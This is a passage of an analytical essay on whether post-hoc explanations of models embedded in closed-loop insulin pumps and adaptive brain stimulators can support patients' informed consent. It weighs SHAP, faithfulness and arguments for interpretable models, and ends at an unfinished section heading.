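# Whether post-hoc explanations can support informed consent to AI devices that act on the body

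## Closed-loop devices, post-hoc explanations and informed consent

A closed-loop medical device measures something in the body, computes a response, delivers it without waiting for a person, and then measures again. Some insulin pumps, for example, take readings from a glucose sensor and change the dose every few minutes. Some brain stimulators implanted in people with Parkinson's disease raise and lower their current as the electrical activity around the electrodes changes.

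Closed-loop devices, like other treatments, require the patient's informed consent. A patient given a tablet or a conventional implant agrees to something fairly definite, such as a dose or a level of current that a clinician has chosen. With a closed-loop device, the patient agrees to a rule that will keep producing new treatment for years. This rule, together with its fixed safety limits, is the device's control policy.

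Some control policies are short enough to fit on an index card, but others contain a trained model, a program whose internal numbers come from fitting data rather than from equations an engineer wrote. An embedded model is a trained model whose output determines what the device does. A large model has so many internal numbers that reading them does not explain its output. Machine-learning researchers have developed post-hoc explanations for such opaque models. A separate method generates these explanations after the model has produced an output, usually by scoring how much each input contributed to it.

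Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc explanations can help a patient give informed consent. Some think these explanations can supply part of what a patient needs to know. Others think the device must use a model whose own rule a person can read. Still others think patients need evidence of how people fare on the device, and that explanations of its computations are mostly irrelevant.

### An automated insulin system

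People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does damage over years, and too much can push glucose low enough to cause confusion or a seizure within hours.

Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, review the systems now on sale. All of them join a sensor, a pump and a control algorithm in a cycle that runs roughly like this:

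1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, which trails the glucose in the blood.
2. From the latest readings and the rate at which they are changing, the algorithm forecasts glucose, most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead.
3. The algorithm compares the forecast with a target and computes a change in the steady background flow of insulin, or a small extra dose. Safety rules limit the result.
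4. The pump delivers the insulin, and about five minutes later the cycle starts again.

At that pace a system can compute a dose 288 times a day.

The forecast is needed because insulin acts slowly. According to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks at one to two hours. A dose computed only from the present reading would therefore take effect late, and nobody can remove it once it is under the skin. The delay is also one reason most products are still "hybrid", meaning the user has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. Galeano and colleagues name one exception, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which needs only the user's body weight to start and a rough description of each meal.

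Engineers wrote most of the algorithms in these products. The MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative control, which computes the dose from how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target, and how fast it is changing. Control-IQ, Omnipod 5, CamAPS FX and DBLG1 use model predictive control, which forecasts glucose for each possible dose from equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin, then selects the dose whose forecast stays closest to the target. The MD-Logic system uses fuzzy logic, a set of if-then rules that imitate a clinician's reasoning. Some products also adapt their settings to the user over time. An engineer can follow the equations in a predictive controller line by line, though a patient could not.

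So far, trained networks have been used as copies of these controllers. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* describes a study of fifteen adults that the university's Boris Kovatchev called the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), describes the network as an implementation of the university's existing predictive controller. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that glucose stayed in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original controller. The network needed a sixth of the computation.

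*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a week-long test in six adults of a system whose neural network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of this system's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low blood sugar.

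If a network was trained to copy an existing controller, an engineer who wants to know why it gave a dose can run the original controller on the same inputs and study that, which is more than most opaque models allow. This option is lost if developers instead train networks on the results of dosing, as researchers in reinforcement learning (where a program improves by trial and feedback) would like to do. There is little randomized evidence for either approach. Rodrigues and colleagues searched up to July 2026 and found seven randomized trials of AI-assisted insulin management of any kind, and several of those tested tools that advise a doctor or patient, who then decides the dose.

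### An adaptive brain stimulator

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with pulses of current through electrodes in one of two small brain regions. A conventional stimulator delivers the same current regardless of what the patient is doing or when they last took medication. An adaptive stimulator also records the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of nerve cells near the electrodes, and a processor in the implant computes the signal's power in a chosen frequency band. The band is usually in the beta range, 13 to 30 cycles per second, where power tends to rise when medication wears off and movement becomes slow and stiff.

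What happens next is simple enough to state in full. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe the two modes in ADAPT-PD, the main trial of a commercial adaptive device:

- In single-threshold mode, the current goes to its upper limit when beta power rises above a line and to its lower limit when beta power falls below it. Each change takes 250 milliseconds.
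- In dual-threshold mode there are two lines. Above the upper one the current creeps up, below the lower one it creeps down, and in between it holds still. The rates are much slower, about 2.5 minutes for a rise and 5 minutes for a fall.

The clinician sets the current limits for each patient. Earlier studies had let the current drop to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes came back. The ADAPT-PD investigators therefore set the lower limit at a current that still gave acceptable relief.

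A rule like this is an inherently interpretable model, simple enough for a person to read and follow, so it needs no post-hoc explanation. But reading it does little to help a patient predict life with the device. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, report that in ADAPT-PD, 22 participants had more good hours a day (hours of easy movement without troublesome involuntary movements) in the dual-threshold mode than on continuous stimulation, and 13 had fewer. The comparison was open-label, so patients' expectations may have influenced what they recorded in their diaries. In Busch, Kaplan and colleagues' *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), six of eight patients on the commercial dual-threshold system chose to stay on it, again knowing which mode they had. Even with a rule this simple,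 nobody can yet tell in advance which patients will do well.

Trained models are also being tested in closed-loop devices. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026) aimed to change the stimulation current with each swing of the leg. For each of five patients, they searched every recording site and every frequency band between 2.5 and 50 cycles per second for the signal that best marked the swing, then programmed it into a linear classifier in the implant. In one patient's left hemisphere, the best band was 42 to 44 cycles per second, outside the beta range. The result is still a band and a threshold, so anyone can read it, but this kind of search gives no reason why that band should work in that patient.

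In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on brain recordings to distinguish activities such as sitting, standing and walking, then switched the stimulation to match the activity. Other groups have analysed recordings but have not yet used the results to control stimulation. In *Multitarget brain implants enable generalized decoding of Parkinson's disease symptoms*, machine-learning decoders used signals from several brain sites in 16 patients over 581 hours at home, and predicted slowed movement about 135% more accurately than beta power alone. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* uses the architecture behind today's language models to forecast the beta signal.

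As of autumn 2026, the worry about opaque embedded models mostly applies to trial devices and the generation after them. The products that most patients now take home run on equations, rules and thresholds. But if combinations of signals keep predicting symptoms so much better than one frequency band, manufacturers will want to use them.

### What informed consent consists of

Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements. Capacity is the patient's ability to take in the relevant facts, weigh them and reach a decision. Disclosure is the clinician's part, telling the patient what the treatment is, what it may do, and what the alternatives are. Understanding means that the patient has grasped what the clinician disclosed. Voluntariness means that nobody has coerced or manipulated the choice. Authorization is the act itself, by which the patient permits this treatment and not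 merely goes along with it. (What the law obliges a clinician to disclose is a separate matter.)

Closed-loop devices make all five elements of informed consent harder to secure. Galeano and colleagues point out that many older people with type 1 diabetes have some cognitive decline, which threatens capacity and understanding in a group that may benefit greatly from automation. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 researchers, nearly all from adaptive stimulation trials. Of these, 74% raised consent and patient understanding as a concern. Some feared that patients with no other helpful treatment would feel pressure to join, especially if the investigator was also their doctor. Some had seen patients forget that the treatment was experimental, or hope for a "silver bullet".

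One interviewee doubted whether a patient can fully consent to moment-to-moment changes, because "it's almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". That seems too strong, since people often authorize a policy rather than each action taken under it, as when they let a surgeon deal with whatever they find during an operation or let a fund manager invest their savings. Still, a person who authorizes a policy needs some idea of its range, and the interviewee is right that a signature on the day of implantation covers many later events that the patient never considered individually.

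An explanation of a model's outputs can be directly relevant to disclosure and understanding. It does not improve a patient's capacity to consent, and may strain that capacity if it gives a tired or forgetful patient one more thing to interpret. It also cannot relieve the pressure on someone who has run out of other treatments.

### Before, during and after

The value of an explanation also depends on when the patient gets it.

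Post-hoc methods explain a model's outputs, and before a patient accepts the device, the model has not produced any for that patient. A clinician could show explanations from other people's records, or average the scores over thousands of cases to show which inputs the model depends on in general. Either might help the patient understand the device, but neither would describe what it is going to do to them. This is a difficulty because consent is mainly about the decision to accept the device.

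While a closed-loop device is running, nobody can read an explanation for a change of current that takes a quarter of a second, or for each of 288 insulin doses a day. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a hospital system that recommended insulin doses to doctors, who adopted 98.9% of the recommendations but could review and refuse each one. A closed loop acts without this review. Explanations could still accompany rare or large actions. A researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues proposed that a stimulator alert the patient when it detects involuntary movements and is about to lower the current, so that the patient could override the change. Unlike a form signed two years earlier, such an alert would let the patient continue or stop consenting while the device is in use.

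After a device does something harmful or puzzling, there is a specific output to explain and time to study it. For example, a man wakes at three in the morning with dangerously low glucose and wants to know why his pump kept delivering insulin. One researcher imagined a stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder that mistakes a patient's good mood at a family wedding for hypomania, an abnormally elevated state, so that the patient's symptoms return during the party. An explanation then comes too late for the original consent, but it can inform the next decision about whether to carry on, change the settings or switch the device off.

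Explanations at this stage can describe how the model used its inputs, but not whether those inputs were accurate. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that electrical signals from the heart and from movement can contaminate the beta recording and trigger stimulation. A score that attributed the change of current to "high beta power" would then describe the computation correctly, but the patient would not learn from it that the recording was at fault.

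### Kinds of post-hoc explanation

Suppose an insulin pump cuts its flow at two in the morning, after its owner went for a run the previous evening. A post-hoc method could explain this in several quite different ways.

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. For an automated insulin pump, it might give high scores to the glucose trend and the insulin still active from dinner, and a score near zero to the time of day. *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces* (Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena, 2023) groups the methods that researchers apply to models of brain signals, and most of the methods it lists produce such scores. Some trace the output backwards through the layers of a network, and others remove or alter inputs and record how the output changes.

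A saliency map is a feature attribution shown as a heat map over an image. On a brain scan, it colours the regions that most affected the output. Developers can colour a glucose curve in the same way, for example by showing a steep fall at one o'clock in red.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. For the pump, it might say that insulin would have kept flowing if glucose had been 15 mg/dL higher at two o'clock. This is close to what people usually want when they ask why something happened, though Rajpura and colleagues found that this kind of explanation was still unexplored for brain signals. One weakness is that many different changes would usually have changed the output, and the method has to select one.

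A simplified model that a person can read stands in for the opaque one. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It varies the inputs slightly around the case being explained, collects the opaque model's outputs, and fits a small formula to them. The formula may match the model closely for inputs close to this one night's but be badly wrong for an afternoon after a large lunch.

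A written explanation describes the device's action in words, such as "Insulin was reduced because your glucose was falling after exercise." A fixed template or a language model can turn scores into such a sentence. This is the most patient-friendly form of explanation, but it adds a step between the reader and the computation, and that step can introduce errors.

### The Shapley value

The feature attributions most common in medical work are based on an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should divide their joint earnings when some members' contributions depend on who else is present. He proposed imagining the members arriving one at a time, crediting each with the increase in the total when they arrive, and averaging each member's credit over every possible order of arrival. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee applied this rule to models, treating the inputs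 as the members and the model's output as the earnings. Their family of methods for estimating these averages, called Shapley values, is known as SHAP.

Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*. The Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

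The term in brackets is the difference made by adding input *i* to the inputs in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Take a model that predicts the change in a person's glucose over the next hour from two inputs, a dose of insulin and a portion of carbohydrate. With neither input it predicts a change of 0. With insulin alone it predicts −10 mg/dL, with carbohydrate alone +60, and with both +30. There are only two orders of arrival:

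| Order | Credit to insulin | Credit to carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, then carbohydrate | −10 − 0 = −10 | 30 − (−10) = +40 |
| Carbohydrate, then insulin | 30 − 60 = −30 | 60 − 0 = +60 |
| Average | **−20** | **+50** |

The two values add up to the prediction, +30. The method's values always add up this way (strictly, to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with no inputs), which is a large part of its appeal. It is the only rule that does this while also giving equal credit to inputs that contribute equally, no credit to inputs that never change the output, and consistent results when two models are added together.

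Without the insulin, the model's forecast would have been +60, which is 30 higher, although the −20 seems to mean that it would have been only 20 higher. Insulin lowers the forecast by 10 when there is no food and by 30 when there is, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, a difference that the model never produces. The score is a fair division of credit, so it doesn't answer "what if I had not taken it?", and a patient deciding whether to trust a pump is probably asking something like that.

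Most models cannot run with an input missing, so computing *v*(*S*) requires a substitute value, such as an average over other patients or a sample from their records, and the scores change with the substitute. The number of sets also doubles with every added input. Two hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate entries at five-minute intervals make 72 inputs and more than 10²¹ sets. SHAP software therefore estimates the scores for most models, and two estimates for the same prediction can differ.

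### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model depends on, and plausibility is how convincing it is to its reader. The two often go together, but neither guarantees the other.

Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023), in *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a deep network for simulation, not dosing, on records from 18 people who used home-built closed loops. The network predicted glucose more accurately than a standard mathematical simulator, but its SHAP values indicated that it had confused the roles of insulin and carbohydrate. The records make this mistake easy because people take insulin when they eat, so large doses tend to coincide with rises in glucose.

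Suppose a network has learned to treat a large insulin dose as a sign that glucose will rise. The explanation "insulin raised the prediction" would be faithful to the network, though any diabetes nurse would call it nonsense. A second explanation, "carbohydrate raised the prediction and insulin lowered it", is plausible because it matches physiology, but it is false about this network. A patient who receives the second explanation will feel reassured about a model that could forecast a rise when glucose is about to fall. A pump acting on that forecast might give more insulin to a patient who has already had a large dose.

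Neither the patient nor the nurse can detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it more carefully. A researcher can learn whether an explanation is plausible by asking the people who read it, but testing whether it is faithful requires changing the inputs and checking whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies.

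## The view that post-hoc explanations can support consent

Supporters of post-hoc explanations argue that without them, a patient can accept or refuse a treatment but may have no grounds to weigh. For example, a doctor might recommend an operation because a program ranked it first, even though neither the doctor nor the program's developers can say why it did.

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) develop this argument for clinical decision support, meaning software that advises a clinician who then decides. They argue that consent depends on understandable information about the nature and risks of a procedure, and that a clinician who uses an opaque system may be unable to provide that information. A patient who learned afterwards that a recommendation came from such a system could fairly ask for an explanation, and the clinician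 would have none to offer. They acknowledge that ethicists have not agreed on whether a doctor must disclose the use of an opaque model.

Amann and colleagues also worry about values. A model that developers trained to prolong survival may suit one patient but not another, depending on how much time each would give up to suffer less. Amann and colleagues think patients need to see which variables most affect the model's output before they can tell whether the model fits their own priorities. This part of the argument is weaker. A ranking of inputs shows what moves the output, but not what the developers trained the model to achieve, and the developers could tell the patient that directly.

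Amann and colleagues compare consenting to the use of AI with consenting to an MRI scan, for which a patient needs to know the core principles and the risks but not every detail. For a trained model, they think the physician should explain at least what goes in, what comes out, and how the model learned from examples. They also distinguish explaining how a system reaches its conclusions in general from explaining one particular output. Doctors can give only the general explanation for most laboratory tests, because they know the chemistry but can't explain why a particular sample gave a particular number.

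### What an approximate explanation can do

Critics reply that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that they still have three benefits.

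The benefit most relevant to consent is functional understanding, or knowing how a system behaves without knowing its internal computation. Scientists often learn from idealized models that are, strictly speaking, false. Hatherley and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They argue that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system, and is better placed to decide how much weight to give its outputs and to explain this to patients.

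Suppose a pump's owner is given a simple formula: on nights like last night, the pump gives slightly more insulin for every 10 mg/dL of extra glucose. If the pump behaves that way, the owner has learned something true, even though the network in the pump may contain no such formula. Under this defence, then, an explanation doesn't have to copy the network's computation, but it does have to describe the pump's behaviour correctly. A reassuring explanation of a network that mixes up insulin and carbohydrate would not meet that requirement.

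The second benefit is accuracy, for which Hatherley and colleagues rely mainly on Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In that experiment, 113 radiologists each judged 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. All of them saw a model's score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the regions behind the score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from images without lesions. Calculated from these figures, the success rate on those images rose from about 68% to 77%.

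Hatherley and colleagues quote a summary from the paper, that experts with heat maps were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This fits a parallel experiment in which factory workers inspected circuit boards. Those with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the model's errors, against 86.4% for those without. But the radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer errors than those without (50.8% against 57.7%). They also followed correct predictions more often (82.1% against 72.4%), so the heat maps seem to have made them more likely to agree with the model whether or not it was right. This improves average accuracy when the model is usually right, but does little to help a patient whose X-ray the model misreads. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of such studies, also found both positive and negative effects from adding explanations or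 statements of uncertainty.

The third benefit is that, according to Hatherley and colleagues, an explanation can contribute evidence when a clinician has to justify a decision, although it cannot establish that a recommendation is correct. They would combine it with what Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call institutional explanations, which cover matters such as how the developers designed the system and tried to avoid bias. They would also add information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. All this seems useful, but a clinician could tell a patient most of it without any post-hoc explanation.

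Hatherley and colleagues also concede that a justification can be sound without being the real reason for a decision, but that nobody can then safely act on it. For example, a manager might turn down a proposal for lack of money but actually fear for their own position, so finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, if a pump's app attributes a lower dose to exercise when the model was responding to the time of day, a user who skips the run will wrongly expect the usual dose.

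### Explanations for a shared decision

Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, calls for practical and incomplete explanations that suit a particular clinical situation and are good enough for a doctor and patient to decide together. She says these explanations must accompany thorough testing of the system, first on existing records and then in the clinic where doctors will use it.

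Gerdes takes her main example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An accurate but opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Gerdes argues that without some account of why, the doctor cannot responsibly discuss the recommendation with the woman, and the woman lacks the information to consent. The woman could learn from test results that the system is usually right about patients, but she also wants to know which facts about her make such drastic surgery preferable to the next-ranked treatment.

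Ploug and Holm have proposed a right to contest AI diagnoses, which would include information about the system's data, possible bias, performance, and part in the decision. Gerdes thinks this information is valuable for the experts who assess systems for hospitals but could overwhelm a patient who already has a diagnosis to take in. She prefers a short explanation chosen by the doctor because it is easier to use. She doesn't explain how to tell when an explanation has left out so much that it misleads.

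### The argument in steps

Nobody here sets out the whole route from explanation to consent. Hatherley and colleagues mention patient autonomy only in passing, and their three benefits go to clinicians in the first instance. Put together, though, the three papers support an argument along these lines:

1. Informed consent requires a patient to understand a treatment's nature and main risks well enough to compare it with the alternatives. Medical ethics and the law of disclosure settle how much understanding that is.
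2. When an opaque model determines the treatment, the patient needs some functional understanding of the model. People who would give patients evidence of outcomes instead reject this premise, and research on what device users want to know bears on it.
3. A post-hoc explanation can describe what the model responds to accurately enough for this purpose, without reproducing the computation. Tests of faithfulness on medical scans, on records with missing tests, and on glucose and brain signals can confirm or refute this.
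4. A clinician who reads such explanations understands the model's behaviour better and judges better when to rely on it. Experiments on users test this premise.
5. The clinician can pass that understanding on to the patient. Experiments with patients and other lay readers test this, as do checks on explanations that language models put into plain words.
6. Post-hoc explanations can therefore help a patient give informed consent.

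The conclusion is only that explanations can help, so it could hold for some devices and fail for others, and it is compatible with a patient consenting without them. Premise 3 is the most likely to be false. If clinicians learn nothing from explanations, or can't convey what they learn, the patient is no better informed. If the explanations are wrong about the model, a clinician who communicates well will give the patient a false belief about the treatment.

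### When the device acts alone

Premises 4 and 5 assume a clinician between the model and the patient. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that patients depend on the clinician to understand an explanation and convey it accurately. The doctor in the breast cancer case can reject the recommendation, and the radiologists in the X-ray experiment judged every image themselves, but a closed-loop device acts without a clinician's review.

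The accuracy benefit came from clinicians and a model working together, so it does not carry over in its original form to a closed-loop device. The X-ray model alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, higher than that of radiologists without heat maps but lower than that of radiologists with them. In a closed loop, only the model's own performance would count, and a heat map does not improve that while the device is running.

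Hatherley and colleagues propose reducing over-reliance by making users wait 30 seconds, or form their own judgement, before they see the model's recommendation. These remedies also fail when the device acts on the model's output before anyone sees it. In *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2024) suggest that when time is short, a well-designed opaque system might be ethically preferable to a poorly designed explainable one.

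Gerdes discusses one system that acts without a clinician, an opaque algorithm at a Copenhagen hospital that reads knee X-rays and decides whether a patient gets an MRI scan straight away or goes for further consultation. She thinks neither the patient nor the radiologist needs a post-hoc explanation. It is enough to know that the algorithm follows the Danish clinical guidelines and that the hospital monitors its performance. The stakes are low, and a radiologist can override a decision that doesn't fit, such as when a patient with arthritis also has a broken leg. The stakes are much higher with an insulin pump, so by her standard it calls for an explanation, but it gives its doses outside any consultation.

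The argument holds only for conversations before the patient accepts the device and at later review appointments, when a clinician who has studied the explanations can tell the patient what they show. This does contribute to consent, although it leaves most of the device's actions unexamined.

Patients could also read explanations themselves. Many pump users already manage their own treatment day to day, and someone who knows how the system reacts to an unannounced snack can act on that knowledge. Senoner and colleagues offer some encouragement, because untrained people who inspected the same circuit boards also did better with heat maps, by 6.3 percentage points. But a heat map shows anyone where to look for a missing component, while a score that attributes a dose to "glucose trend" gives a pump user nothing comparable to check. Most users also lack a diabetes nurse's sense of when an explanation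 is absurd. Users might instead learn how the system reacts by wearing it for a few weeks, or by watching simulated days with a clinician. Defenders of post-hoc explanations would have to show that the explanations add something to what users can learn in those ways.

### The comparison with doctors

Defenders also answer the charge that these explanations are reconstructions by arguing that doctors' explanations are too. Hatherley and colleagues argue that experts often misdescribe how they reached a judgement and people rely on them anyway, so it is unclear why software should meet a higher standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

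Studies of doctors provide evidence for this. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) recorded which information 30 general practitioners looked at while deciding on prescriptions, then compared it with the doctors' own ratings of what had influenced them. The ratings resembled what the doctors had looked at, but not what they had used, as measured by a statistical analysis of their decisions. Harries's thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), found that doctors overrated the importance of certain cues. It rejected the possibility that they knew how they really weighed the cues but couldn't put it into words.

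So an explanation can't be rejected just because a person or program produced it after the event. Requiring explanations to be perfectly faithful would rule out much of what doctors tell patients now.

The comparison with doctors does not show that post-hoc explanations are as good as a doctor's. A doctor who says "I lowered your dose because your kidneys are weaker" has made a commitment. If the kidneys recover, the patient can ask for the old dose back, and a doctor who refuses will have to give a new reason or admit to being inconsistent. Even if the kidneys did not prompt the original change, having given that reason will tend to shape what the doctor does next. A SHAP score does not affect what the model it describes does next.

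In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that post-hoc methods do not reliably supply either motivating reasons, which move someone to act, or normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. The distinction itself seems to help the defence, because it means that a justification can do its job without being a faithful causal history. An appeal judge, for example, assesses whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out what really moved the trial judge. But an approximation of a model does not reveal what produced its output, and an automated procedure for approximating models does not track what would make a decision right. "The glucose trend contributed most" is not yet a reason to give insulin. A reason would be that, at this level and rate of rise, a small dose now is safer than waiting.

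The study of general practitioners is also a problem for defenders who cite such findings. If doctors are often wrong about what drives their prescribing, and patients are still right to trust them, that trust must rest mainly on things other than the accuracy of the doctors' explanations, such as their training, their results, and the fact that they answer for their mistakes.

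## The view that only interpretable models can support consent

Defenders of post-hoc explanations accept that these explanations only approximate the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this makes them unfit for decisions with serious consequences. If an explanation matched the opaque model on every input, people could use the explanation instead and would not need the model. So wherever an opaque model is needed, any readable explanation of it must be wrong for some inputs.

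The reader also can't tell which inputs the explanation gets wrong. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. She argues that because one explanation in ten is wrong, nobody can trust any given explanation, or the model it describes. For a pump that computes 288 doses a day, that would mean about 29 wrong explanations daily.

This argument is incomplete, because a manufacturer can run the model and the explanation on the same inputs and find every case in which their outputs differ. It is harder to detect an explanation that matches the model's output but gives the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and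 criminal history, and COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions". Large insulin doses are also correlated with meals, so a formula fitted to a pump's doses could attribute them to meals even if the pump was responding to something else.

Rudin's main examples are decisions about bail, credit and diagnosis, where someone can stop and consider a single case. Her argument is stronger for a closed-loop device, because the patient agrees in advance to actions that nobody will review. If a patient consents to a pump because of an approximate description, that description may be wrong about the next dose, and the patient may find out only from the dose's effects. The description is also likely to be least accurate during a fever or after unusually hard exercise, since the data it is based on include few such days.

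However, patients often consent on the basis of descriptions that don't predict what will happen to each of them. A doctor who says that a drug helps seven people in ten is telling the truth, even though it won't help the other three. A manufacturer could similarly report that an explanation matched the pump's behaviour on 90% of test nights. Rudin's argument therefore rules out presenting an approximation as what the device will do, but not presenting one with a measured error rate. An error rate based on outputs alone would still miss mistakes like the one about COMPAS.

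### Rules that a clinician can tell a patient

Rudin says developers usually make a model interpretable by restricting its form so that people can use it or so that it is consistent with what they know about the subject, though she offers no single definition of an interpretable model.

The simplest example in a device is the adaptive stimulator's single-threshold mode, which switches the current between two limits when beta power crosses a threshold. According to *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?*, such systems work in steps of 100 milliseconds, and the signal usually has to stay past the threshold for 200 to 500 milliseconds before the current changes. Stanslaski and colleagues report that in ADAPT-PD a crossing on one side of the brain changed the current on both sides.

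If the limits were 2 and 3 milliamps, a clinician could tell the patient: "Your stimulator measures one brain rhythm about ten times a second. When the rhythm stays above a level I have chosen, the current on both sides rises to 3 milliamps within about a second. When the rhythm falls back below that level, the current falls too, but never below 2 milliamps. The stimulator has no information about what you are doing or when you last took your tablets, except through that rhythm."

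All of this holds for every action the device will take unless someone changes the settings. A feature attribution can't support a promise like that because it describes only one past output. The last sentence is also useful because, as Rudin points out, people often need to combine a model's output with facts the model doesn't have, which is hard if they can't see what it already uses.

A small linear detector is almost as easy to state. It multiplies a few signal measurements by fixed weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. *Sleep-Aware Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Control* describes implants that run two such detectors while patients are at home, one for the state of the patient's movement and one for sleep. On one side of one patient's brain, the implant delivered 2.6 milliamps when a fast rhythm called gamma was strong and 3.2 milliamps when it was weak. The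 investigators took strong gamma as a sign that involuntary movements were coming.

Zhu, Shin and Shoaran (2021), in *Closed-Loop Neural Prostheses with On-Chip Intelligence*, consider single thresholds too crude because they have low sensitivity and cause many false alarms. They favour decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests and need little power or memory. The chip in *NeuralTree* (2022) stores its tree in 2.93 kilobytes, while a recent rival of a different type needed 70. In recordings from one person with Parkinson's disease, the *NeuralTree* chip correctly classified 82.6% of the time windows with tremor and 78.4% of those without.

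Zhu and colleagues call their tree-based models highly interpretable, which is fair for a single short tree that tests one measurement at a time. But their designs also include ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, and oblique trees, in which each test uses a weighted sum of several measurements. Even if such a model uses little memory, a person could check every step and still be unable to say what it does overall.

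### A glucose formula

Della Cioppa, De Falco and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing high-risk glucose forecasting errors by evolving interpretable models*, built formulas that forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead but do not set doses. Their program starts with 200 candidate formulas, keeps and recombines the better ones, and repeats this for 1,000 generations. Every formula has the form

$$\hat{G}(t+30) = \Gamma(G) - \Theta(I) + \Omega(C)$$

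Here *G* stands for glucose readings from the last half hour, *I* for the estimated insulin in the blood, and *C* for the rate at which the gut absorbs carbohydrate. The program selects the three expressions, but it always subtracts the insulin term and adds the carbohydrate term. The fixed signs are meant to preserve the known effects of insulin and carbohydrate, which the network studied by Emerson and colleagues had mixed up.

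For one patient, the program produced this formula when its only goal was a small average error (in mmol/L):

$$\hat{G}(t+30) = G(t) - 0.70\,I(t) + 0.75\,e^{\sin C(t+15)}$$

The patient might be glad to know that the forecast starts from the latest reading and does not depend on whether glucose has been rising or falling. The formula also has two faults that an engineer can find on paper but few patients could. With no food to absorb, the sine is 0 and the exponential is 1, so the formula still adds 0.75 mmol/L, or 13.5 mg/dL. And because a sine rises and then falls, beyond some point a larger meal would lower the forecast.

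### Whether readable models are less accurate

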